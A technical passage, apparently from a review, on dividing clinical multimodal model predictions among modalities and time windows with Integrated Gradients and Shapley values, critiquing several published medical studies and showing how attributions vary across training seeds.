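Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this an advantage. In their example, x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂, IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101, which they find more reasonable than an equal split because the output is far more sensitive to x₁. The argument is weaker for whole modalities, since the number of columns can depend on how a hospital stores its data. A hospital might record blood pressure as one average value or as separate systolic and diastolic values.

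### The Shapley value with modalities as players

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides a joint gain among players who join a game one at a time. To apply it to modalities, let v(T) be the model's output when the modalities in the set T have the patient's data and all others are at their baselines. Start with no modalities and add them in some order, recording how much the output changes as each one joins. A modality's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all possible orders. With two modalities there are two orders, so

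φ(notes) = ½ [v(notes) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(vital signs)]

For F = n · v₁ · v₂, adding the notes first changes nothing, and adding them second raises the output from 0 to 1. The notes therefore get ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, and the vital signs get ½ by the same calculation. This rule gives an equal split for all four models in the table above. Three modalities can be added in six orders. A modality's average then gives a weight of 1/3 to its effect when added first, 1/3 to its effect when added last, and 1/6 to its effect in each of the two ways it can be added second.

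The equal split comes from treating whole modalities as players. If every input is a player, each of the three gets 1/3, so the vital signs get 2/3, as under IG. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) found that the two procedures generally give different results. They proved that the results agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group of features, and the groups are statistically independent. Independence matters because their method replaces absent features with values that are likely given the known ones. If a fixed baseline replaces the absent features, the additive form is enough. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summing single-feature values, which also takes far longer to compute.

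IG and modality-level Shapley values can also differ because IG depends on the model's behavior between the baseline and the patient's inputs. Take F = n(1 − n)v, again with inputs that go from 0 to 1. The output is 0 at the baseline, with either modality alone and with both, so both Shapley values are 0. But along the straight line from the baseline to the patient's inputs, the output rises and then falls back to 0, and IG gives −1/6 to the notes and +1/6 to the vital signs. Each modality's absolute share is therefore 50%, even though the prediction equals the baseline's.

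A finer method can then divide each modality's Shapley value among its words or pixels. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. It masks the image, the text or both, calculates the two Shapley values, and uses them to set each modality's total attribution. A separate method scores the tokens, and these scores only determine the ranking within each modality. A clinical study could use IG to score the tokens.

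Another option is to leave the interaction undivided. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) did this in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, for models that predict brain tumour survival from microscope slides and gene activity. They ran each model with both modalities, with each one alone and with neither, replacing any missing modality with its average embedding. Across four kinds of fusion, the slides contributed about 40%, gene activity about 55% and the interaction about 4%. Even a model built to multiply the two modalities had an interaction of only 3.7%. The choice of replacement affected the results here too. For one model, using zeros instead of averages raised the interaction from 3% to 12%.

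The paper's formulas count half of the interaction between modalities twice. In its worked example, the output is 0 with neither modality, 0.4 with the slides alone, 0.6 with gene activity alone and 1.05 with both, so the interaction is 0.05. The formulas give 0.425 to the slides and 0.625 to gene activity (the paper prints 0.6), which already adds up to 1.05, and then count half of the interaction again as a separate term. A consistent report would give either 0.425 and 0.625, or 0.4, 0.6 and an interaction of 0.05. If the published percentages follow the printed formulas, the true interactions are about twice as large as reported, though still small. When the interaction is this small, the rule for dividing it has little effect on modality-level Shapley shares.

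### Shapley shares in a hip-fracture model

*Feature importance to explain multimodal prediction models* (Van de Beld, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier example of such shares, for a model that predicted death within 30 days of hip-fracture surgery. The data covered 1,669 patients aged 71 or older at a Dutch hospital, of whom 131 died. The model combined patient details known before surgery, such as laboratory results and mobility, with a hip X-ray, a chest X-ray, and the vital signs and medication during surgery.

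The table gives each modality's average share over 25 training runs, and the AUROC of a model trained on that modality alone.

| Modality | Share | AUROC alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patient details | 70.3% | 0.78 |
| Vital signs | 10.4% | 0.49 |
| Chest X-ray | 7.3% | 0.50 |
| Hip X-ray | 7.0% | 0.50 |
| Medication | 5.0% | Not reported |

The vital signs and the two X-rays together received about 25% of the attribution, but none of them predicted death better than chance by itself. There is also no sign that they helped in combination with the patient details, since the AUROC of the full model was also 0.78. As with demographics in *PiCME*, a modality can receive attribution without improving the predictions. The shares also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.5 percentage points for the vital signs.

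Van de Beld and colleagues calculated a Shapley value for each of the 81 numbers in the layer where the model joins its modalities, rather than for each modality as a whole, and then added the values up by modality. Each modality supplied 16 numbers except medication, which supplied 17, so differences in input count hardly affect the shares. They describe the shares as based on absolute contributions, but their printed formula adds up signed values. It is unclear from the paper which of the two produced the 70.3%.

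For one patient, the model predicted a risk of 80.7%, compared with an average prediction of 36.2%. The patient details contributed 46 percentage points, slightly more than the difference of 44.5, because the other modalities together lowered the predicted risk. The signed share of the patient details was therefore about 103%.

### Histology and CT in a renal cancer model

*When Slides Met Scans* (Krishnamoorthy and Pal, 2026) applies IG to a survival model for renal cancer, using data from 210 patients, 46 of whom died of the disease. The model takes tissue slides (histology) and a CT scan. The slides are summarised as 16 groups of similar tissue patches, and the scan is encoded as up to 32 regions around the kidneys. Attention layers then let each modality's representation draw on the other's, and the model outputs a risk score on a standardised scale.

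The IG baseline replaced the contents of both modalities with cohort averages. One high-risk patient had a score of −0.47 at the baseline and +1.92 with the real data. Adding the attributions for histology (+1.58) and CT (+0.81) to the baseline score gives the real score: −0.47 + 1.58 + 0.81 = 1.92. Histology's share of the attribution for this patient is 1.58 / 2.39 = 66%. Across all patients, histology's median share of the absolute attribution was 77%, with an interquartile range of 62% to 87%.

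The results of models trained on one modality change how these figures should be interpreted. The C-index in the table is the probability that the model assigns the higher risk to whichever of two patients dies first, so 0.5 is chance. The study trained two histology models.

| | Histology | CT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution for the high-risk patient | +1.58 | +0.81 | +2.39 |
| Median share of absolute attribution | 77% | 23% | 100% |
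| C-index | 0.706 and 0.730 | 0.671 | 0.760 |
| Risk percentile of the high-risk patient | 49th | 82nd | 86th |

Histology had more than three times CT's share of the attribution, but by itself it was only slightly better at ranking patients. It isn't clear that combining the two helped. The fusion model's C-index was 0.030 higher than that of the better histology model (95% interval −0.151 to 0.211) and about 0.090 higher than that of CT alone (95% interval −0.086 to 0.265). So the study can't establish that adding histology to CT improved the ranking, even though histology received most of the attribution.

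For the high-risk patient, histology received twice as much attribution as CT, even though the histology model placed this patient in the middle of the cohort and the CT model placed the patient near the top. One possible reason is that the percentiles come from models trained without this patient, while the attributions explain a model trained on all 210 patients, including this one. That model could have learned details of this patient's slides that happened to coincide with an early death. Attributions for patients left out of training would show whether histology still receives more attribution than CT.

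Part of histology's 77% share may also come from marks on the slides rather than from tissue. The attribution maps highlighted a ring of blue ink and possible traces of the scanner, which Krishnamoorthy and Pal describe as potential shortcuts. They filtered such marks out of the displayed maps, but the model could still use them.

The setup may have favoured histology in other ways. The baseline kept each patient's own CT region positions and number of regions, so neither could get any attribution, even if the model used them. The paper also doesn't state whether it took absolute values of single numbers or of totals for whole groups and regions, which changes how many terms are summed for each modality. Histology has 16 × 3,073 = 49,168 single numbers and CT has at most 32 × 512 = 16,384, but histology has only 16 groups, while CT has up to 32 regions.

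A second patient, who was still free of the disease outcome after 5.6 years, had contributions of −0.05 from histology and −0.01 from CT. Histology's share is 83%, but the two contributions together lowered the score by only 0.06. They are small even though this patient was at the 15th percentile of risk. If the baseline score was about −0.47 here too, the baseline already represented a below-average risk, and the patient's data only had to lower the score slightly to reach that percentile.

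### Which summaries to report

Because each way of adding up conceals something different, a study should report several of them. Suppose that patient 1 has two findings in the notes with attributions of +3 and −3, and a vital sign with +1. Patient 2 has one finding in the notes with +2 and a vital sign with −1. The same five attributions give very different shares:

| Summary | Notes | Vital signs | Notes share | What it hides |
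|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed totals for each patient | 0 and 2 | 1 and −1 | 0% and 200% | Opposing findings within a modality |
| Average of the signed totals | 1 | 0 | 100% | Patients who cancel one another out |
| Average size of the totals | 1 | 1 | 50% | Direction, and opposing findings within a modality |
| Average absolute sum over inputs | 4 | 1 | 80% | Direction, and the effect of noise and input count |
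| Modality-level Shapley values, or separate effects and interaction | Needs extra model runs | Needs extra model runs | Needs extra model runs | Which words, pixels or hours mattered |

A study should report the signed totals first, in the units of the output, because they are the only IG summary that adds up to each patient's change in output. If there are many patients, it can show the distribution of the totals instead of listing them. An average share of 50% could mean that every patient is close to 50%, or that half are at 0% and half at 100%. Hasić and colleagues also use the signed values for image, text and interaction to find unusual cases. They measure how far each case's three values are from those of similar cases, and send the most isolated cases for review. They note that this check can miss a common shortcut because the cases that share it look typical.

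Comparing the average absolute sum with the average total size shows how much of a modality's attribution cancels. In the example, these are 4 and 1 for the notes, so most of the notes' attribution cancels. To see where, the researcher can add up the attributions within each sentence, or within each region for an image, and then sum the absolute values of those totals. If this new absolute sum is much lower, most of the cancellation was between neighbouring inputs and may be noise. If it stays high, the notes contain sentences that push the prediction in opposite directions, and the report should show some of them.

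## Measuring importance over time windows

An importance profile can divide a prediction by time as well as by modality. A clinician might ask whether a high predicted risk comes from the patient's condition on admission or from the last few hours. IG gives every hourly value its own attribution, and because IG satisfies completeness, a researcher can add these up within each time window.

### Building a table of modalities and windows

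For a record with K features and T time points, the attributions form a K by T table. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* uses this layout in a user study, with the median of 100 randomly chosen training cases as the baseline. The study then standardises each patient's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This makes unusual values easy to spot, but a patient's standardised scores always sum to zero, so window totals have to come from the original attributions.

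Martin, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable multimodal deep learning models for variable-length sequences in critically ill patients*, applied IG to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward. Their networks take the structured record and the clinical notes at every hour of an intensive care stay. They predict death within 24 hours, discharge within seven days, and whether the patient will start, within four hours, ventilation or drugs that raise blood pressure. IG gave contributions from both modalities at each hour and linked risk to oxygen saturation and to words such as "weaning" and "extubation".

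Suppose that a model of this kind takes six hours of heart rate, oxygen saturation and notes. Each note enters as an embedding, so the first step is to add up the attributions over the embedding to get one number per hour. These are made-up results for one patient:

| | Hour 0 | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
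| Oxygen saturation | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Notes | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Adding up the rows of each modality and the hours of each window gives the modality-by-window table:

| | Hours 0–2 | Hours 3–5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Notes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

The grand total, 2.8, is the change in the output from the baseline. Dividing a cell by 2.8 gives its share of the whole prediction, and dividing it by its window's total gives its share within that window. For the notes in the later window, these shares are 14% and 22%. Anyone publishing a table of these shares has to state which divisor they used.

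Attributions should be computed for the inputs, not for the recurrent network's hidden state. The hidden state at hour 5 contains information from all six hours (0 through 5), so its attribution can't be assigned to a particular hour.

All the cells in the table also have to come from the same method. *T-MoXAI* (Inha, Vali and colleagues, 2026) explains predictions of fertility treatment outcomes with three methods: Shapley values for each clinic visit, attention weights for the modalities within a visit, and IG for individual clinical measurements. The IG attributions within a visit don't sum to that visit's Shapley value, so the three sets of results can't go into one table.

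### Windows of different lengths

A long window collects more attribution than a short one simply because it contains more hours. In their readmission study, Zhang and colleagues report how a transformer's attention is spread over the first 48 hours of intensive care. They name hours 12–36 as dominant, followed by hours 0–12, but the 12–36 window is twice as long as either of the others.

| Window | Length | Share | Share per hour | Relative to an even spread |
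|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours 0–12 | 12 hours | 37.9% | 3.2% | 1.5 |
| Hours 12–36 | 24 hours | 42.3% | 1.8% | 0.8 |
| Hours 36–48 | 12 hours | 19.7% | 1.6% | 0.8 |

Importance per hour is clearly highest in the first window and barely higher in the middle window than in the last. The middle window covers half the total time, so an even spread would give it 50% of the importance, but it has only 42.3%.

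Even the first window's lead comes largely from a single hour. Zhang and colleagues list the ten hours with the largest weights, led by hour 0 at 0.0806 and hour 1 at 0.0352. The list implies that the weights for hours 0–11 must add up to between 0.22 and 0.26, so hour 0 supplies about a third of the window. The other 11 hours average between 2.2% and 2.4% each. Windows of 0–1, 1–24 and 24–48 hours would have given a different result from the same weights. Plotting a bar for every hour avoids this problem, and a report that uses windows should give both totals and hourly rates.

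The same list shows that the hourly weights and the window shares were divided by different totals. None of the 38 unlisted hours can have a weight above 0.0136, so all 48 weights sum to at most 0.75, while the window shares sum to 100%. The missing weight may be the weight of the model's summary position on itself. The summary position is an extra element in the sequence whose final state represents the whole record.

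These percentages are attention weights, not IG results. The paper's introduction says IG was used to explain the important time windows, but its appendix describes the figures as attention from the summary position to each hour. IG supplied only the shares of the individual vital signs and of the continuous background variables. An attention weight has no sign and doesn't measure an effect on the output. The transformer also has two layers, so by the second layer the vector for hour 0 can contain information from other hours. IG on the hourly inputs could give quite different windows.

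The clinical labels are doubtful too. Zhang and colleagues call hours 36–48 "pre-discharge", but they count hours from admission. The median stay was about 52 hours, and for a patient who stayed a week this window closed five days before discharge. They interpret hour 7 as the morning clinical review, although patients arrive at all times of day. Their conclusion that the model gives more weight to the effort of stabilising a patient than to calm before discharge therefore has little support. Counting hours backwards from discharge would test this better.

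### Carried-forward values, uneven sampling and padding

Nurses and laboratories don't measure every variable every hour, so developers often fill the gaps in hourly tables by carrying the last value forward, as Zhang and colleagues did. IG then gives each copy its own attribution.

Suppose that a model averages lactate over 48 hours and a patient has one measurement, at hour 6, which is 1 unit above the baseline. The value is carried forward to the end, so hours 6–47 each get an attribution of 1/48. (The hours before the measurement are at the baseline and get nothing.)

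| Window | By hour of the table | By time of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Hours 0–12 | 14% | 100% |
| Hours 12–36 | 57% | 0% |
| Hours 36–48 | 29% | 0% |

In the hourly table, lactate appears to matter most on the second day, when nobody measured it. To correct this, a researcher can add up the attributions of all copies of a measurement and assign the total to the hour it was taken. This requires a record of which values were measured and which were copied.

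Sampling rates can also differ within one input. In *Real-time prediction of cardiorespiratory deterioration during paediatric critical care transport*, Kapur, Li and colleagues (2026) predict whether a critically ill child will deteriorate in the next 15 minutes of a transfer between hospitals. Their transformers take one value per second for the last 15 minutes (900 time steps) and five-minute averages for up to two hours before that (up to 24 steps). With the full two-hour history, if every step had an attribution of the same size, the last 15 minutes would get 97% of the absolute total, although they cover 11% of the time. But including the earlier data in training raised the AUROC for respiratory deterioration from 0.794 to 0.851.

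Kapur and colleagues summed absolute attributions over time so that positive and negative values would not cancel. Blood pressure from an arm cuff ranked first in the respiratory model, even though a cuff takes readings only occasionally. They carried each reading forward, so if the cuff inflates every five minutes, three readings fill 900 steps. Oxygen saturation also has 900 steps, so cuff pressure contributes no more terms to the sum than other vital signs, but far more than age or weight. This may have contributed to the finding that vital signs outweighed background data. Separate models provide better evidence for that finding. For respiratory deterioration, the AUROC was 0.846 with vital signs alone and 0.669 with background data alone.

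They also plotted attributions against the vital signs of a two-year-old. The attribution rose sharply when oxygen saturation fell below 94%, and again at each of three spikes in blood pressure. They take this as evidence that the model's logic matches clinical thresholds. But an attribution contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the input's distance from the baseline, so it rises sharply whenever the measurement does, even in a linear model with no thresholds.

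Stays also differ in length, and developers pad the short ones with filler values to a common length. Martin and colleagues mask the padding so that their networks skip it, and it therefore gets no attribution. Without a mask, the filler gets attribution whenever it differs from the baseline. Missing readings may cause a related problem. Zhang and colleagues' patient table gives a mean body temperature of 68.9 °F and a median of 95.5 °F, which suggests that patients without any temperature readings were entered as 0 °F. If the model received those zeros too, the missing readings could get large attributions in every window.

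Padding matters again when a study averages over patients. Suppose that 100 patients are present for the first 12 hours, 20 remain after 36, and each has an attribution of 1 in every window they are present for. Averaging over all 100 gives 1.0 for the first window and 0.2 for the last, while averaging over only those present gives 1.0 for both. A study should report how many patients each window contains.

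### Heartbeats that don't line up

In an ECG, a sample's position in the heartbeat matters more than its time. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) uses a person's resting ECG as the baseline for a network that recognises physical activity. The resting and activity recordings can start at different points in the heartbeat, and this mismatch produces attributions unrelated to the activity.

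For example, suppose the patient's trace has a spike of height 1 at sample 3, the baseline has an identical spike at sample 5, and the model adds up the samples. Sample 3 gets +1 and sample 5 gets −1. The signed total is correctly 0, but the absolute total is 2, so an ECG identical to the baseline except for its starting point would reduce the other modalities' share of the total importance.

Getnet and colleagues shift the baseline by up to one heartbeat and keep the position where it best matches the patient's trace. But a single shift can't line up every beat if the heart rates differ. If the patient's heart rate is 120 beats per minute and the baseline's is a resting 60, every second beat in the patient's trace still has no matching beat in the baseline.

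### Models that favour the latest step

Many models that predict continuously put most weight on the newest data. Take a recurrent model that halves its running score every hour and adds the new reading:

sₜ = 0.5 sₜ₋₁ + xₜ

With six hourly readings of 1, a baseline of 0 and the last score as the output, the newest reading gets an attribution of 1 and each earlier reading gets half as much as the one after it (0.5, 0.25 and so on). The latest hour therefore gets 51% of the total and the latest two get 76%. This describes the model accurately, because changing the newest reading has the largest effect on the output. The first hours may still have contained a warning, because when the readings barely change, the newest one repeats most of what the older ones already showed.

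Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, consider this concentration on the current step a failure of the attribution methods. They applied 14 methods, including IG, to a model that predicts every five minutes whether circulatory failure will begin within 12 hours. The model is causal, so each prediction can depend only on current and earlier data. A full record covers seven days, with 231 features at each of 2,016 time steps, and IG scores all of these values separately for every prediction.

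They illustrated the results on two patients, chosen because each had seven complete days of data and more than one period of circulatory failure. For each patient, they compared the importance maps for two predictions made five minutes apart. The maps from the gradient, SHAP and feature-removal methods differed sharply between the two predictions, although a patient's condition should rarely change much in five minutes. The gradient and SHAP maps also showed almost no importance for steps before the current one.

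Such jumps can happen in this model, but the test set had 5,069 stays, and two patients are too few to tell how common the jumps are. If maps jumped for half of all patients, two patients picked at random would both show a jump a quarter of the time, and these two were not picked at random. Yadav and Subbian compared the maps by eye, without a measure of similarity, and did not report whether the prediction changed between the two steps. If each map is concentrated on its own current step, the maps will differ somewhat because that step moves forward by one. Aligning the maps by time before the prediction, and summing each one over windows such as "the last hour", would remove this part of the difference.

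The task covers only patients who are not already in circulatory failure, but the paper describes both patients as in failure at the time steps it examines. The model may therefore never have learned to make sensible predictions at those steps. Some of the removal-based maps also assigned importance to data from after the prediction, which is impossible if the model is causal and the scores are for that prediction alone. This suggests a fault in the calculation or the model more than a weakness in the methods.

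Yadav and Subbian recommend methods that learn a mask trained to hide parts of the record while preserving the prediction. Two of these, DynaMask and ExtremalMask, produced smoother maps that assigned more importance to the time before the onset of failure. But DynaMask is partly optimised for smoothness over time, so a smooth map is not evidence that the model behaves smoothly. A stronger study would compute window totals for several hundred random patients at neighbouring time steps and compare changes in those totals with changes in the output.

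### Temporality-aware IG

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) adapt IG to time series in *TIMING*. They point out that with an all-zero baseline, every point on the line from the baseline to the input is a scaled-down copy of the whole record. A heart rate that doubles over the day still doubles in every copy, so IG never tests how the model responds when that pattern is broken. The scaled-down copies may also be unlike anything in the training data.

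TIMING holds randomly chosen stretches of the record at their real values while the other values move from zero to theirs. By default, each stretch covers one variable for 10 to 48 consecutive hours. An input's score is its average attribution over the random choices in which it was not held fixed.

TIMING does not satisfy completeness, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the two inputs in the earlier example, which go from 0 to 1, are now two hourly readings, and F = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂. Standard IG gives each reading 2, for a total of 4. When x₂ is held at its real value, x₁ gets 3 instead. If x₂ is held there half the time, x₁ averages 2.5. The same goes for x₂, so the scores total 5 although the output changed by 4. TIMING scores can rank the hours, but summing them within windows no longer splits the change in the prediction into parts that add up to the whole.

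Jang and colleagues also changed how attributions are tested. The usual test removes the highest-ranked values all at once and records how far the prediction moves. If one value raised the output by 3 and another lowered it by 3, removing both changes nothing, so a method that correctly ranked them first scores poorly. Jang and colleagues instead remove the values one at a time and add up the size of every change, which gives 6 in this example. The table shows results for predicting death in hospital on MIMIC-III. Higher is better in every column.

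| Method | One at a time, replaced by zero | One at a time, replaced by the average | All at once, replaced by zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.549 | 0.243 | 0.1 |
| TIMING | 0.597 | 0.250 | 0.4 |
| ExtremalMask | 0.305 | 0.154 | 23.4 |

(The first two columns remove 10% of the values. The last removes 20% and gives the fall in the predicted probability in percentage points.)

TIMING's advantage over IG is modest when zeros, which are also the baseline for both methods, replace the removed values. When averages replace them, the gap is 0.007, about half the standard error of either score. For this clinical task, such a small advantage is little reason to give up completeness. TIMING's gains were larger on other datasets, and it doubled IG's score on one of boiler faults.

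ExtremalMask, which Yadav and Subbian recommend, does far better than IG on one test and far worse on the other. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) describes a similar difference between two established tests. One ranks values by absolute attribution and replaces them with values from a case of the opposite class. The other ignores negative attributions and draws replacements from a chosen distribution. A claim that one method is more faithful than another therefore needs to include the name of the test.

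Results are also mixed on data where the relevant inputs are known. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), IG located the relevant parts of ECGs better than DynaMask, scoring 0.418 against 0.328, where 1 is perfect. Jang and colleagues found that the mask method ContraLSP recovered far more of the relevant values than TIMING in one of their synthetic datasets, with recall of 0.851 against 0.434, but they argue that a model may not use the values that generated the answer.

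For window totals, the most useful of these checks is what the software package *xaitimesynth* (2026) calls relevance mass accuracy. The researcher plants a signal in a known window and measures the fraction of total attribution that falls inside it. Because of Jang and colleagues' objection, it is worth first confirming that removing the signal changes the trained model's output.

### Laboratory results near the last ECG

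In *MedM2T*, Kuo and Tseng (2025) train a model to predict hospital admission for cardiovascular disease within 90 days, using records that can go back years. For heart failure, they applied IG to a version of the model that used background data and eight kinds of laboratory test. The attributions were largest in the windows closest to the patient's last ECG, especially for markers of kidney function and heart muscle injury. They consider this consistent with how heart failure worsens.

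That may be right, since recent results usually reflect a patient's current state better than older ones. Window length doesn't explain the pattern. The windows are cut at the 5th, 10th, 20th, 40th and 80th percentiles of time before the ECG, so the nearest one holds only about 5% of the results.

But the model also adds the results from earlier windows to each later one. The nearest window therefore contains the patient's whole laboratory history, and some of its attribution may belong to old results. A recurrent network processes the windows in both directions, which could favour the windows at either end. The data can include tests from up to three days after the ECG, as long as they precede the day of admission. Doctors who already suspect heart failure order more tests, so the results near the ECG may partly reflect that suspicion.

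Retraining the model with each result included only in its own window, and with no data from after the ECG, would distinguish between some of these explanations. Replacing the recent values with averages while keeping their dates would show how much the prediction depends on the values themselves.

The same analysis gave the background data 37% of the attribution, the laboratory results 33% and the interaction between them 30%. The laboratory results accounted for 86% of the interaction, so dividing it in that proportion would raise their share to 59%, ahead of the background data. Neither set of shares includes the ECG, although removing it harmed heart failure prediction more than removing either of the other two modalities.

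## Repeating the analysis across random seeds

Modality shares and window totals describe one trained model. The random seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order in which patients are presented. Training the same architecture on the same patients with a different seed can produce a model that is just as accurate but has very different shares and totals.

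### Equally accurate models with different shares

Suppose that a finding in the notes, a, and a finding on the X-ray, b, are identical for every patient in the data. A model adds them with weights w and 1 − w:

F = w·a + (1 − w)·b

Since a = b, the output equals a for every patient, whatever w is. For a patient with both findings and a baseline of (0,0), IG attributes w to the notes and 1 − w to the X-ray. The notes' share is 90% in a model with w = 0.9 and 10% in a model with w = 0.1, and no test on these data can distinguish the two models.

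IG's attributions are correct for both models. But a 90% attribution to the notes in one model doesn't show that the architecture relies on the notes, or that evidence of pneumonia appears mainly in the notes, because the data don't constrain w.

The starting weights determine w. Training begins with weights w₁ and w₂ and adjusts them by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Because a = b, the two weights always have the same gradient and move by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, each rises by a total of 0.4, and they end at 0.7 and 0.3, which sum to 1. If the starting values are swapped, the weights end at 0.3 and 0.7.

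The models' predictions differ when a and b differ. This may happen after the hospital changes its scanner, for example, if the X-ray misses some cases that the notes mention.

| Model | Notes share | Both findings | Notes only | X-ray only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.9 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| w = 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| w = 0.1 | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the hospital acts on outputs above 0.6, only the first of the three models still catches the patients whose pneumonia doesn't show on the X-ray.

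Real modalities are never identical, but a small difference between them hardly helps to tell the models apart by AUROC. Suppose the outcome always equals a, and b is wrong for 2% of the patients who die and 2% of the survivors. A model with w = 0.7 then has an AUROC of 1, and a model with w = 0.3 has an AUROC of 0.9996, a difference too small for any ordinary test set to detect.

Many training procedures also penalise large weights. In the example, this penalty gradually removes the difference between the weights, so every seed ends with a 50/50 split. If the developers had stored the notes finding on a scale twice as large, the same penalty would give the notes an 80% share for every seed. Agreement across seeds therefore doesn't make the split meaningful, because the split can depend on how the data were scaled.

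### How starting weights can pick a modality

In a deep network, a small initial advantage for one modality can grow until the network learns from that modality alone. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that when a network with one encoder per modality is trained jointly by gradient descent on a simplified data distribution, the encoders learn only a subset of the modalities. This offers an explanation for why the best model with one modality sometimes outperforms a model trained on several.

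A toy model shows how the starting weights can determine which input gets the attribution. Let F = u³a + v³b, where a (the notes) and b (the X-ray) are again identical and the target is 1 when both are 1. The gradient for u is proportional to u², so a weight twice as large grows four times as fast. Suppose u starts at 0.02 and v at 0.01. During training, the difference 1/v − 1/u stays fixed at 100 − 50 = 50. When u has grown to about 1, 1/v is still about 51, so v is only about 0.02. The output is then correct, so training stops. The X-ray's share of the attribution is below 0.001%, although it carries the same information as the notes. Swapping the two starting weights gives the X-ray nearly all of the attribution.

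Later work supports the idea that the starting state matters. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) notes that Huang and colleagues analysed joint training from random starting weights. It adds a first stage that deliberately sets the starting state, to stop competition between modalities before joint training begins.

*Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation* (2023) measured competition between modalities in trained networks and found it in every case tested. How strongly a modality competed had no detectable correlation with how informative it was, so the strongest competitor need not be the most useful modality. On UR-Funny, a humour-detection dataset, audio always competed most strongly, followed by text and then video, with both early and late fusion. Chance alone would not produce such a regular order.

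Pretraining can determine which modality a model relies on, regardless of the seed. In *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026), small transformers learned to classify from examples in their input. When a model learned one modality first and a second one later, the first became the primary one. When it learned both together from scratch, the second had the stronger effect. The paper concludes that the primary role depends on the training schedule and on which modality sits next to the labels in the sequence. A clinical model that combines a pretrained text encoder with an untrained laboratory encoder may therefore favour the notes with every seed. Repeating the training with new seeds would not reveal that pretraining caused this preference, because every run starts with the same pretrained text encoder.

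### Retraining the same architecture

In an early test on medical images, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (*Agree to Disagree*, 2021) repeatedly fine-tuned the same pretrained image network to detect oedema, using 77,483 chest X-rays from MIMIC. They changed only the seed or the order of the training data. Accuracy stayed close to 76%, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point.

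To compare two of the resulting models, they trained a simple classifier to predict which model an attribution map came from. Consistency ranges from 0, when the classifier is always right, to 1, when the maps are indistinguishable and it is right half the time. For IG, consistency was 0.203 when only the seed changed and 0.115 when only the data order changed, so the classifier was right about 90% and 94% of the time. For SHAP, consistency was 0.333 when only the seed changed. A support vector machine on images of handwritten digits reached 0.944 with SHAP. Training that kind of model has a single best solution, so the seed has little effect on the result.

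Watson and colleagues also scored the quality of each explanation, for instance by checking whether it predicted the effect of changing the input. These scores correlated only weakly with consistency, so a model's attributions can score well and still change when the model is retrained.

But a low consistency doesn't mean the differences are large. If one model always gave a pixel a value of 0.60 and the other always gave it 0.61, the classifier would be right every time and the consistency would be 0. The paper describes the score as the classifier's training accuracy from ten-fold cross-validation. If this means accuracy on the maps the classifier learned from, it overstates how easy the models are to tell apart.

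In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (September 2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues separated the sources of randomness in training. They trained pools of 100 models that differed only in their starting weights, only in data order, only in dropout (the random switching off of units during training), or in all three. They used three tabular datasets and two datasets of small images, none of them clinical. They kept the models whose accuracy was within a set margin of the best, with margins from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. For pairs of these models that predicted the same class for the same input, they measured how many top-ranked features the two shared.

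On the tabular data, different starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap, and varying everything gave results much like varying only the starting weights. The sources of variation differed less on the images. These patterns held for IG and three other attribution methods. On the images, a stricter accuracy limit hardly changed the overlap, so discarding the slightly weaker models would not have fixed the disagreement. Predictions also varied between models with similar accuracy, and on one image dataset at least two such models disagreed on up to about half of the images.

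Some attribution methods are themselves random. SHAP, for example, usually fills in absent features from a random sample of background cases, so it can give different results for the same model and patient. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the model's seed and the explainer's seed separately, with five runs of each, on four tabular datasets. The model's seed generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets (392 and 988 cases), while the explainer's seed caused more on the two with about 45,000 cases.

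Many clinical datasets, including those of the hip-fracture and renal cancer models, are closer in size to the small datasets, so the training seed deserves particular attention for them. IG with a fixed baseline has no explainer seed, so any difference between runs comes from the model. Expected gradients draws reference cases at random, so it has an explainer seed as well.

Hwang and colleagues also show that the choice of measure can hide instability. When they measured the distance between attribution vectors, almost no pair of runs differed by more than a randomised reference. Yet for a transformer on the larger credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs with random background samples. Small changes can reorder features whose attributions are close, or two modalities whose shares are near 50%.

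Changing the type of model can matter more than changing the seed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP attributions on 24 tabular datasets, using only models that made identical predictions. In 35.4% of comparisons, the rank correlation between the models' attributions was below 0.5. Most of the disagreement was between models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models, while models of the same type agreed well.

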